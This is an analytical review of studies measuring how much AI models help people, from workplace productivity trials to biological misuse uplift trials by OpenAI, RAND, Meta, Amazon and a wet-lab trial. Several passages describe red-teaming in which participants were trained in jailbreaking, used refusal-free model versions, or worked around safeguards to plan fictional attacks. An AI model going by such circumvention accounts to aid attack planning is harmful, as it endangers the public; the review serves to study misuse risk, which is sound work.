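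People who defer to the model more often can score higher without having better judgement. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions, and a participant who overrules it is right 20% of the time. Someone who defers at random on half the questions scores 40%, and someone who defers at random on nine in ten scores 56%, though neither can tell a good answer from a bad one. If the model were right only 10% of the time, the person who defers more would score lower, at 11% compared with 15%.

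In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants scored below the AI system advising them, which was right 75% of the time. When the researchers gave participants more detail about the system's advice, the share of decisions in which they correctly followed or overruled it rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. Almost all the improvement came from participants agreeing with the system more often, whether it was right or wrong.

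Relying too much on a weak model can make people much less accurate. In five experiments described in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could consult an AI that was usually wrong. They almost stopped admitting that they did not know, and when they were not paid for accuracy, they were right about a third as often as people with no AI. Paying for correct answers made them consult the AI less and overrule it more.

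Subject knowledge only partly protects people from being misled by a model. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a study in which wrong suggestions, presented as coming from an AI, cut radiologists' accuracy from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. The more experienced radiologists lost less accuracy, but the suggestions still misled them.

Two features of the biology study made it harder for participants to learn to judge the models well. Most of the people answering written questions were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for correct answers, whereas an attacker would care a great deal about being right. The staff running the sessions also lacked the answers to most of the questions, so they could not tell participants when a model had misled them.

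In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people learned within a few rounds how far to trust a model, but they saw the correct answer each time. The researchers note that such prompt feedback may be rare outside an experiment. A failed laboratory step also gives feedback, but more slowly, and it doesn't always show which piece of advice was at fault.

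### Scores over the session

In the biology study, scores in the model arm rose between half-hourly checkpoints on suites including World Class Biology and the Human Pathogen test. Participants may have been learning to use the models or just completing more of the work, and the checkpoint scores can't show which. Comparing the ten non-STEM participants' first weeks with their last would be a better test of learning, since they used models repeatedly over two months, but the paper tracks scores only within tasks.

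The time limits also restricted participants less than they seem to. Participants could stop once they felt they had made no real progress since the previous checkpoint. Someone who accepted a model's first answer and saw nothing to improve could finish long before the limit, and extra hours would not have helped them.

Participants with models felt more confident than controls at every checkpoint. Both groups were overconfident, and overconfident users have little reason to keep checking their answers. When participants were 100% sure of an answer, their average score was about 0.45 with a model and about 0.35 in the control group.

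The 13-hour virology problem was the only suite that showed no uplift. Zhang and colleagues suggest that giving participants the key paper removed much of what a model could contribute, and two details support this. Models working alone did not get the paper and consistently found suitable literature themselves, and one control participant wrote that the problem was more manageable without a model than tasks that involved a lot of searching.

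Nobody ran the problem without the paper, so the explanation remains a guess. Results also varied across the problem's six parts. People with models did clearly better on one, controls did better on three, and the first was a tie. The instructions for the final part accidentally left out a required section that accounted for three of the ten grading criteria, so the researchers scored people on the other seven. With only about 15 people on the problem, the comparison could have missed a sizeable effect in either direction.

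This matters because the problem was the longest in the study and the closest to a real project. The largest gains came on questions and short coding problems, so the overall odds ratio is weak evidence of uplift on work that takes days.

### How much inexperience explains

Six of the eight suites depend on the same ten people. Each person answered many questions, which is why the study could detect uplift so clearly, but the sample is still only ten users. If two or three of them habitually chose a weak model or distrusted good answers, scores on all six suites would be lower.

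Participants alternated between working with and without a model, so each person's scores could be compared across the two conditions. But anything they learned about biology from a model could help them on the next question without one, which would raise the control scores and make uplift look smaller. The order of conditions was fixed rather than random, so participants could also predict when they would next have a model and adjust their effort.

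The participants' backgrounds are the strongest evidence against inexperience as the main cause. Some people in both groups had already worked in prompt engineering or model evaluation, and Zhang and colleagues describe the participants as ranging from science students to expert red-teamers. Many misuse trials would struggle to recruit people with that much practice.

The paper does not give separate scores for the participants who had some practice. If they did much better than the rest, complete beginners scored even further below the models than participants did on average. If they did no better, that kind of practice was not enough to close the gap, and the gap has another cause, perhaps their limited knowledge of biology or a habit of overruling good answers.

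Riedl and Weidmann offer better evidence that skill with a model is a separate ability. They estimated how well each person did alone and with AI, adjusting for question difficulty. The two abilities were related, but at least 38% of the variation in skill with AI could not be predicted from how people did alone. People whose messages showed a better sense of what information the model had benefited more from using it, but were no better at solving problems alone.

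However, Riedl and Weidmann measured skill with AI over a short set of questions, so they could not measure how much of that skill a person could gain with months of practice.

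## Learning curves in studies of AI at work

A learning curve describes how a person's results with a tool change as they practise. Its shape determines how much inexperience lowers measured uplift, but most misuse trials are too short to show the curve. Workplaces offer better evidence, because people there have used AI tools for months.

### Developers who worked more slowly with AI

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran the most disputed of these studies. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who maintain publicly available software projects. On average, the programmers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

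Each developer listed tasks that needed doing, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI (95% interval 2% to 39% longer). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. This error of about 40 percentage points is a reason to doubt people's reports that practice has made them faster with AI.

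### Whether inexperience explains the slowdown

Nearly all the developers had used chatbots, most for tens to hundreds of hours, but only 44% had used Cursor. The researchers gave them live training and checked that they could get Cursor to edit their code and could undo its changes.

AI slowed developers who already knew Cursor about as much as those who didn't. Leaving out up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks from each developer also made little difference to the slowdown. This second check is limited because the average developer did only 8.5 such tasks, which leaves data mainly from the few who did many, and because eight tasks amount to only about 16 hours of practice.

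Becker and colleagues also grouped tasks by how many hours the developer had used Cursor before and during the study. They saw no clear improvement over the first 50 hours. The only developer with more than 50 hours worked about 25% faster with AI.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) took the trial's results as a sign of a steep learning curve. He suggested that the trial mainly measured people who were slower because they were still learning the tool, and pointed to the one fast, experienced developer.

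A second developer, who had misreported their experience, later told the researchers they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down, and including both developers lowers the estimate for people with over 50 hours from a 25% speedup to roughly zero. The trial therefore no longer provides evidence that long practice helps, though two people are too few to show that it doesn't.

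Nate Rush, one of the trial's lead researchers, replied to Willison that earlier studies had found AI sped up developers with similar or less experience with their tools, so inexperience could not explain why this trial came out differently. He added that long practice with AI might make people worse at working without it, which would increase the measured benefit even if they had become no better with AI. But he accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn, and that the trial could not test this.

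Rush's first objection suggests that inexperience is not the whole explanation. Practice might still have improved the results in all of these studies, including those that found a speedup.

The developers' knowledge of their own projects is a better-supported explanation for the slowdown. AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they knew well. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and some described wasting time on AI-generated code that didn't account for unwritten facts about the project. Participants in a misuse trial who are new to the subject have much less knowledge of their own, so the slowdown is a poor guide to how a model would affect them.

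### The second experiment

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The results appeared in Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 people | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
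| Late 2025, 10 returning | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The returning developers' apparent improvement may come from practice, better tools or both. During 2025, many developers took up coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task with little supervision. Everyone with six more months of practice was also using models that had improved for six months, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

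Comparing against the new developers doesn't solve this problem, because they weren't beginners recruited to test the effect of practice, and many worked on smaller and newer projects. The 14-point difference between the two late-2025 groups is also about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

### People who will not work without AI

The second experiment also had a recruitment problem, which METR (2026) considered serious enough to make the results unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more developers to refuse.

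The developers who did join chose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% of them said they had held some back because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another submitted tasks but completed none of those assigned to be done without AI.

This kind of selection can hide most of the benefit. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on four of five tasks and 50% on the fifth, and developers submit only the first four. The experiment would measure a 4% saving, although the average across all five tasks is about 13%.

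METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds because people who refuse to work without AI were missing from its experiment. These people probably include many of the most practised AI users, so an experiment that requires participants to give up AI can lose those who would show what long practice achieves.

Researchers set the tasks in a misuse trial, so participants can't hold any back, but the trial can still lose people at recruitment. Someone who relies on AI every day may not want to join a paid study that could put them in the control arm for eight weeks. If these people stay away, the model arm has fewer skilled users than the population it was meant to represent, and measured uplift falls.

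### Later results from METR

Giving similar people different models at the same time can separate the effect of a better model from the effect of practice. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, did this with two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 and the newer Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains an AI model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

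Because METR assigned the models at random, practice probably doesn't explain the difference. A newer model alone can apparently produce a larger change than the one METR saw among its returning developers. Practice may still have contributed to that earlier change, and the pilot doesn't measure uplift over working without a model, because everyone had one.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which compared about 700 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, also found larger effects from newer tools. Assistants that suggest code raised the number of lines written by 12%, an increase that could be due to chance, while agents raised it by 30%. Agents arrived later, when many engineers had already used assistants, so some of the difference may come from practice.

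METR (2026) also examined records of work that seven of its technical staff did with Claude Code in January. It estimated that they finished those tasks between 1.5 and 13 times faster than they would have without it. Some of that range may reflect skill, since those who ran several agents at once seemed to save more time. But the seven people did different tasks and chose which ones to give to the agent, and METR treats its figures as a soft upper bound on the true benefit.

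Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who had used AI for programming for 19 months on average. Those with more experience with AI tools reported larger gains. A learning curve would produce this pattern, but people who get more out of AI also have more reason to keep using it. METR employees, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

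### Six months of using Claude

Anthropic (2026), a report on learning curves published in March, uses much more data, but the data are observational. The researchers analysed a sample of a million conversations from one week in February and compared users who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else.

Conversations with the longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. Some of that gap could arise because experienced users bring different tasks. Comparing users within the same narrow kind of task, such as analysing a company's finances, reduced the gap to about 3 points. Also adjusting for the model, the type of use and the user's country brought it to about 4 points.

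The adjustments cannot remove survivorship bias, which arises because the data include only people who still use Claude. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 60% of their conversations and half in 40%, for an average of 50%. After six months, all of the more successful group still use Claude, but half of the less successful group have stopped. The average among the remaining users is 53.3%. It has risen by more than 3 points, about the size of the gap Anthropic found, even though no one has learned anything.

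People who signed up early may also differ from those who signed up later. Many early users of a new technology are technically skilled and might have done just as well in their first week. Anthropic acknowledges both problems and says that data collected over a longer period should help separate them from learning. Following the same people from the day they sign up, including those who leave, would test for learning more directly.

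Claude also judged which conversations in this study were successful. A model can't tell from a transcript whether the advice worked in practice, and a user who says thanks for a wrong answer may look satisfied. If experienced users write clearer requests and finish their conversations more neatly, Claude might rate those conversations higher even when the answers are no better.

Other features of the comparison could hide learning. Tenure is the time since a person signed up, so someone who has used Claude twice in a year counts as experienced, while someone who signed up yesterday after two years with ChatGPT counts as new. The newer group also includes people with up to six months' use. The first hours of use matter most for a short misuse trial, but if users learn most of what they need in their first ten hours, many people in both groups have already done so, and the comparison would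 miss most of the benefit.

The longer-standing users also more often go back and forth with Claude to improve a piece of work, and less often hand over a task with a single instruction. That could be a learned habit that many people in the medical experiments lacked.

### New to the job or new to the tool

*Generative AI at work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, seems to contradict the idea that experience increases the benefit of AI. The study followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a large software company, using data from over three million chats. According to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), an AI assistant increased the number of problems agents solved per hour, and the less skilled and less experienced agents gained most. *Who the Agent Rewards* puts the largest gain at roughly a third and reports that the most experienced agents barely improved.

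"Experience" here means experience of the job. An agent who had answered customers' questions for five years was as new to the AI assistant as one hired the month before. The two kinds of experience can have opposite effects, as in this invented example:

| Problems solved per hour | Without AI | First week with AI | After months with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to the job | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Experienced in the job | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

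New workers gain more from AI than experienced ones because they have more to learn from it. Both groups also improve as they get used to the tool. A researcher who compared only new and experienced workers would therefore find that experience in the job reduces the benefit of AI, while one who compared only the first week with later months would find that experience with the tool increases it.

The assistant also took very little skill to use. It analysed each chat and displayed suggested replies and links to technical documents, which the agent could copy, edit or ignore. Participants in a misuse trial usually face an empty chat window and have to work out what to ask, which the support agents did not. The large gains among new agents show how much people unfamiliar with a subject can benefit when someone else has already worked out how to get useful answers from the model.

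The suggestions were also unusually reliable for this kind of work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the model passed on the habits of the best agents, and *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that less skilled agents began to write more like highly skilled ones. A person attempting an unfamiliar laboratory project has nothing comparable to a support company's large record of problems solved by its best staff.

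In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) gave AI access to a random subset of 673 final-year IT apprentices in Germany. On tasks beyond their training, AI raised performance by 26 to 31 percentage points. Gains tended to be larger on the tasks that apprentices did worst without AI, which matches the customer-support result. They were also generally larger among apprentices with above-average AI literacy.

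This study is the closest workplace parallel to a misuse trial, because the apprentices attempted work they had not been trained to do. It suggests that recruiting people who are new to the subject raises measured uplift, while recruiting people who are new to AI lowers it. The effect of being new to AI is less certain, because the researchers randomised access to AI but not AI literacy. Apprentices who knew more about AI may also have been quicker learners or better programmers, so training the others might not have given them the same gains.

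### Gains tracked over weeks

Measuring AI's effect on the same group more than once shows the learning curve more directly. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a three-month experiment on 133 patent lawyers by the economist David Autor and six Google researchers. Some of the lawyers received an AI drafting tool, and independent attorneys scored everyone's drafts without knowing who had used it.

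After 10 days, lawyers with the tool wrote better drafts than those without it, by 0.34 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary). After 90 days, the difference was 0.38, so another 80 days with the tool added very little. Either the lawyers had learned most of what they needed by day 10, or the tool, which Google had built for this work, was easy to learn. The experiment took no measurements before day 10, so it can't show how much the lawyers improved in the first few days. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed every part of it.

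*Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained more than their seniors while using the tool. At the end of the three months, everyone reviewed a patent application without AI. Senior lawyers who had used the tool did 0.45 standard deviations better than seniors who had not, but junior lawyers showed no average benefit. Only 24 juniors took this test, seven of them in the control group, so the result for juniors is very uncertain.

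An experiment with 573 consultants gave a similar result over a shorter period. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave some of the consultants ChatGPT, along with training in how to use it, for data-science tasks outside their expertise. ChatGPT could not solve the tasks by itself. The consultants who had it scored higher than the controls but below expert data scientists. Afterwards, they were no better at answering technical questions without it. Because they received access and training together, the experiment can't show how much the training helped.

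These two experiments suggest that beginners can do better work with a model without learning much about the subject. An attacker who practised for months might therefore become skilled at using a model and still be unable to recognise some of its mistakes.

Time with a tool also doesn't guarantee practice. Marginal Revolution's *AI and time allocation* (2025) quotes results from a six-month experiment in which half of 6,000 office workers received an AI tool built into their email and documents. Those who used it spent 3 fewer hours a week on email, but the average reduction among everyone who received it was only 1.4 hours. If the tool had no effect on people who ignored it, a little under half used it. Non-users diluted the average effect, as described earlier, even though they had the tool for months.

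### What carries over to misuse tasks

Ordinary use produced little measurable improvement in these studies. METR found none over the first 50 hours, the patent lawyers gained almost nothing after day 10, and Anthropic's gap of 3 to 5 points may not come from learning. The novices and patients in the previous section scored below the models they were using by much more than these gains. More practice of the same kind would probably close only a small part of that shortfall, and Hong and colleagues' four-hour course might not have closed much of it either.

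That conclusion applies to people who use AI for their normal work, who have little reason to study the tool once it is good enough. None of these studies followed people who spent months deliberately learning to use a model as well as they could for one difficult project, so the results don't rule out large gains for a determined attacker.

The results for the apprentices and support agents apply better to misuse than those for METR's developers. A person with no laboratory training resembles someone working beyond their education, and can gain much more from a model than an expert doing familiar work. The effect of AI literacy among the apprentices probably has the same direction in misuse, but its size may differ, because programmers can run their code and see at once whether the model was right, while feedback in a laboratory is slower.

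Estimates of time saved do not translate directly into success rates. Cutting the time per task by 18% means working about 22% faster, which would raise a 5% success rate to only about 6% on a one-stage task with a constant hourly chance of success. A model would raise success rates much more if it let people finish tasks they could never have finished alone. METR's experiments could not detect this effect because their developers could do nearly all the tasks without AI.

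The effects of practice and of better models are hard to separate, which matters when deciding whether to release a particular model. Someone estimating the threat a year from now needs only the combined effect, because an attacker who practises for a year will also have access to newer models.

Even a large gain from practice on one part of a project may do little for the project as a whole. Chen and Stratton found that coding agents led engineers to write 30% more code, but that firms did not complete significantly more projects. Reviewing the extra code took longer, and more of it needed revision. Laboratory work could be a similar bottleneck in a biological project.

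## Early biological planning trials and their time limits

In the first controlled misuse uplift trials in biology, participants wrote attack plans, or answers about parts of an attack, and experts graded them. OpenAI, the research organisation RAND and Meta each published such a trial in 2024, and all three reported no statistically significant uplift.

These trials are outdated because they tested models much weaker than current ones. They are still relevant to whether short sessions lead trials to underestimate uplift, since OpenAI gave participants five hours, Meta six, and RAND up to 80.

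### OpenAI's five-hour trial

For OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), researchers recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 "students" with at least one university course in biology. The students were more educated than the researchers had intended, with a median age of 25. Half of each group, chosen at random, had GPT-4 as well as the internet, so each of the four conditions had only 25 people.

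The biosecurity company Gryphon Scientific wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Graders scored the written answers from 1 to 10 on several measures, without knowing which participants had used GPT-4. Accuracy measured whether an answer included the key steps, and completeness measured whether it included the details needed to carry them out.

About half of the students used language models everyday, but very few experts did. All participants had training in questioning a model, spotting invented answers and getting around refusals (jailbreaking). They could also practise and ask staff questions. The experts then used a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard version.

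| Average gain with GPT-4, in points | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

GPT-4 did not make participants faster, and they did not find the tasks easier with it. OpenAI concluded that the model provided "at most a mild uplift".

The researchers listed the five-hour limit as a weakness, since real attackers would not face one. But 98 of the 100 participants finished in time, and the median time was about three hours in both groups, so more hours for the same tasks would probably have changed little. The tasks' small size restricted the trial more than the limit did. Each task took 20 to 30 minutes on average, which is enough time to look up and write down a procedure but not to discover that it is wrong and try another.

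OpenAI also checked whether people with more experience of language models scored higher and found no effect, but the check was weak because it split small groups into even smaller ones. Experts gained more than students despite having less practice with models. They also knew more biology and used a model that rarely refused, and the trial can't separate these influences. About 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts', and students spent some of their time trying to get around GPT-4's safeguards.

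### The dispute over significance

Whether OpenAI's result counts as null depends on a statistical choice. Running many tests at the usual 5% threshold will produce some false positives, so the researchers applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. They tested each measure on each task for each group, and if all 50 combinations counted, the threshold would fall from 0.05 to 0.001. The trial would then need about two and a half times as many people to have the same chance of detecting a given effect.

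No difference passed the corrected significance threshold, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only one tested.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI didn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, because the trial existed to test whether a model makes people more accurate, and one test would obviously answer that. This is a good objection, though it would be stronger if OpenAI had named total accuracy as its main measure before collecting the data. Choosing it afterwards would bring back some of the risk of a false positive.

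Another of Marcus's arguments is weaker. He noted that experts with GPT-4 were more likely than controls to score at least 8 on each of the five tasks, and put the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in 32. That figure treats the tasks as independent, but the same people did all five. If the abler experts happened to be in the GPT-4 group, they would have raised its results on every task.

He also noted that 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score on one task, compared with 1 of 25 without it. With so few successes, chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable to the model about 17% of the time.

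OpenAI itself cautioned against relying on significance tests here, because statisticians designed them mainly to avoid false alarms rather than missed dangers.

### RAND's seven-week study

Teams in the RAND study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), had much longer. The 45 participants were researchers from RAND and Gryphon Scientific who worked in teams of three. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan for a fictional attacker.

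The main comparison involved 12 teams and four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while the other two also had a language model, either LLM A or LLM B, as the report calls them. Both models were available in summer 2023 and had their safeguards on. The organisers suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone with language model experience. Training consisted of a two-page guide to prompting and jailbreaking.

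Eight specialists scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility or operational feasibility, depending on their expertise. They discussed disagreements before settling on final scores. Mouton and colleagues took the geometric mean of the two scores (the square root of their product), which penalises a plan that is strong on one measure and very weak on the other.

Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower. No plan in the study came close to being workable.

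Twelve teams are too few to estimate an effect precisely. The published team scores give a 95% interval from about 1.25 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. The upper end is a tenth of the scale's range, about the same proportion as the experts' gain in OpenAI's trial. Mouton and colleagues say their sample could have detected a difference of about one point, but an observed difference of roughly that size would only just reach significance, so they would have missed a true one-point effect about half the time.

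Refusals also made the comparison less informative. LLM A declined many detailed questions, especially about biology, and its users went back to searching the web. One team said it "defaulted to using Google instead". This is the same kind of dilution described earlier, but caused by the model's safeguards rather than the users' lack of skill.

LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to repeat questions and check the replies, which slowed them down. One LLM B team said it had got the information it needed, but it received the lowest score of the 12.

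Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of the time. Given the wide interval and the refusals, their data don't support such a firm conclusion. Elsewhere in the report they are more cautious, writing that their results could not disprove a risk and that an attacker with more time or greater skill might still benefit. They did not test a model without safeguards.

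### Teams chosen for their experience

RAND added three teams, all with access to a language model, to one of the scenarios to see how much the members' background mattered. Two "crimson" teams had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. The "black" team was very experienced with language models, including jailbreaking, but had no background in biology or operations. The researchers added the black team after seeing the main teams struggle to get useful answers.

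| Team in the same scenario | Internet only | LLM A | LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Crimson: little experience with models or biology | – | 2.12 | 1.25 |
| Black: very experienced with models | – | – | 5.24 |

The black team and the second crimson team used the same model on the same scenario, and neither knew much biology, but their scores differed by four points. That looks like strong evidence that skill with models helps.

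This reading is inconsistent with the chat logs. According to Mouton and colleagues, the black team did well on biology because it read the academic literature closely, and its main operational ideas didn't come from the model either. Its members may have been good researchers.

The black team's score is also somewhat inflated. The team started late, so only four specialists graded its plan, and they skipped the discussion that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Subtracting half a point leaves about 4.7, still the highest score in that scenario.

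The crimson teams' low scores are also hard to interpret, because no inexperienced team worked without a model. The crimson teams might have scored just as badly, or worse, with only the internet, so the study can't show whether inexperience reduced the benefit of having a model.

Matthew Walsh (2024) concluded in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that who is on a team probably matters more than whether it has a chatbot. The scores fit that conclusion, which implies that a comparison of four teams with eight depends heavily on who happened to be on each team.

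### Meta's six-hour trial

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a trial in which teams of two had six hours to plan a fictional biological or chemical attack. Members of some teams had no formal training, while members of others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. The paper does not report the participants' experience with language models or whether they were trained to use them.

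Participants in the model arm of Meta's trial used a version of Llama 3 that could search the web, run code and search hundreds of scientific papers, whereas OpenAI had switched off browsing and data analysis for security reasons. Specialists scored the plans from Meta's trial on four stages of an attack, and Meta combined these scores into one overall score.

Meta found no significant uplift overall, for either model size, or for biological or chemical scenarios separately. It says a preliminary study had confirmed that the sample was large enough. But the paper doesn't report the number of teams, their scores or the smallest effect the trial could detect, so readers can't tell whether the trial showed that any effect was close to zero or was too imprecise to show much either way.

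### What could explain the null results

| | OpenAI | RAND, main teams | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 100 individuals | 12 teams of three | Teams of two, number unknown |
| Time allowed | 5 hours | Up to 80 hours each | 6 hours |
| Training with models | Taught session and practice | Two-page guide | Unknown |
| Refusals | Rare for experts, about 10% of students' conversations | Frequent with LLM A | Unknown |
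| Effect of the model | +0.88 (experts) and +0.25 (students), accuracy from 1 to 10 | −0.22, viability from 1 to 9 | Not significant, size unknown |

The RAND teams had more time than OpenAI's participants but showed less uplift, which is evidence against short sessions being the main reason for the null results. The comparison is loose, because the trials also differed in their models, safeguards, tasks and scoring, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing estimates from different kinds of study. Still, a lack of time is unlikely to explain a null result after seven weeks, or in a trial where nearly everyone finished early.

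Lack of practice with the models is harder to rule out. The RAND teams had plenty of time to learn in their eighty hours, but much of what they could learn was how to get past refusals. None of the three trials assigned people to different amounts of training or practice, so none can show how much either would have added.

Small samples are the best-supported explanation for OpenAI's result. Average accuracy rose in both groups, and the gain in total accuracy was large enough to pass an ordinary test. The review *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) summed up the early trials that had an internet comparison as all finding "a non-significant increase in risk". A reader could take that as reassurance, but it is also what small trials of a modest real effect would often produce. (RAND's average was in fact a slight decrease.)

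In the published RAND scores, teams with a model did 0.75 points worse on biological feasibility and 0.31 points better on operational feasibility than internet-only teams. A simple average of the two differences gives the same 0.22-point deficit as the geometric mean, so the formula did not cause the null result. The internet-only teams scored between 2.99 and 4.32, so there was no floor effect, and a useful model had plenty of room to raise scores. The specialists' two broad ratings may still have missed smaller improvements, and Mouton and colleagues suggest splitting them up in future studies.

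OpenAI's scoring may have hidden more uplift. Participants who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in the same part of the task. Walsh points out that someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right could score about the same as someone who got nothing right. The rule makes sense if the early mistake would ruin the whole attempt, but it also hides help with the later steps, and an attacker with more time might find and fix the mistake. Rescoring the answers step by step would show how much this mattered, but OpenAI did not publish such an analysis.

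The models' weakness probably mattered too, though the trials can't show how much. None of them reported how well the model did on the trial's tasks when working alone, which would have helped to separate weak models from weak elicitation.

Later evidence suggests that the models, more than the time limits, may explain the low uplift measured in 2024. Zhang and colleagues found that 2025 models gave novices large uplift on most of their biology questions, even with a 90-minute limit. Those questions had known answers, unlike the open-ended plans in the 2024 trials, so the comparison is only suggestive.

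### What later planning trials changed

OpenAI's January trial mixed up the effects of refusals and expertise, but OpenAI soon fixed this problem. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), it again tested experts and novices on all five stages, but randomly assigned people in both groups to the internet, the standard GPT-4o or a research version that did not refuse. Comparing the two versions within each group can show the effect of refusals.

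A much larger trial addressed both time pressure and experience with models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The 527 non-experts spent six hours writing an attack plan, using either an unreleased model or an ordinary search engine.

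The organisers tried to balance the groups by experience with language models. This stops experience from favouring one group, but doesn't make anyone more skilled.

Gupta and colleagues also told graders that a real attacker might have weeks or months to prepare, and that they should not mark a plan down for brief bullet points if its author could clearly have written more. Graders could therefore make allowances for hurried writing, but they could not give credit for ideas that a participant would have had in a second week of work.

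The model produced material uplift for radiological plans but not for biological ones. A gain counted as material if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, a standard that the experts in OpenAI's 2024 trial would have narrowly missed on accuracy. A six-hour session is therefore long enough to reveal uplift on some planning tasks, but it may be too short for biology, where a plan could take longer to work out.

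On the second day of the Amazon trial, some of the participants who had worked without the model spent four more hours improving their plans with it. Gupta and colleagues treat the improvement between the two days as a second measure of uplift. However, nobody spent a second day working without the model, so any improvement could come from the model, the extra four hours or returning to the plan after a break. Bringing back the control group for a second day with only the search engine would have shown how much plans improve without the model.

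## Laboratory trials lasting days and weeks

The eight-week Cambridge trial, run by Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI adds to laboratory biology, tested the hands-on work that written plans leave out. Novices took a short course in using models and then had 156 hours, about twice as long as the RAND teams. The trial did not find a large effect, though it had a better chance of finding one than earlier biology trials if those found so little mainly because of short sessions and untrained users.

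### Results by task

The 153 participants started with an exercise in measuring small volumes of liquid. Three core tasks followed: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. A fifth task, measuring an amount of RNA, opened later. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome, which was success at all three core tasks. Only nine participants achieved this, four in the model arm and five in the control arm.

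The researchers had assumed much higher success rates when they chose the size of the trial:

| Task | Assumed: controls, model arm | Actual: controls, model arm |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53%, 58% | 55.3%, 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5%, 85.5% | 18%, 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 42%, 63% | 12%, 18% |
| All three | 18.8%, 40.4% | 6.6%, 5.2% |

The controls did about as well as expected at growing cells, and the model arm did better than expected. The other two core tasks were far harder than expected. The researchers had assumed that models would help most with assembling DNA, by 27 percentage points, but it was the only one of the five tasks on which the model arm did worse than the controls.

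The main outcome depended on a few people. Fourteen people in the model arm and nine controls produced the virus. Of these, four in the model arm and five controls had also assembled the DNA. The model arm did better on two of the three core tasks but had one fewer success on the combination.

Growing cells was the only core task with enough successes for a useful comparison. The risk ratio was 1.25, with a 95% interval from 0.97 to 1.62. The P value of 0.059 comes from a one-sided test, which checks only whether models help, and a two-sided test would roughly double it. Among the 128 people who kept attending, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without (P = 0.025). This comparison is less reliable despite its lower P value, because people decided whether to keep coming after they knew which arm they were in.

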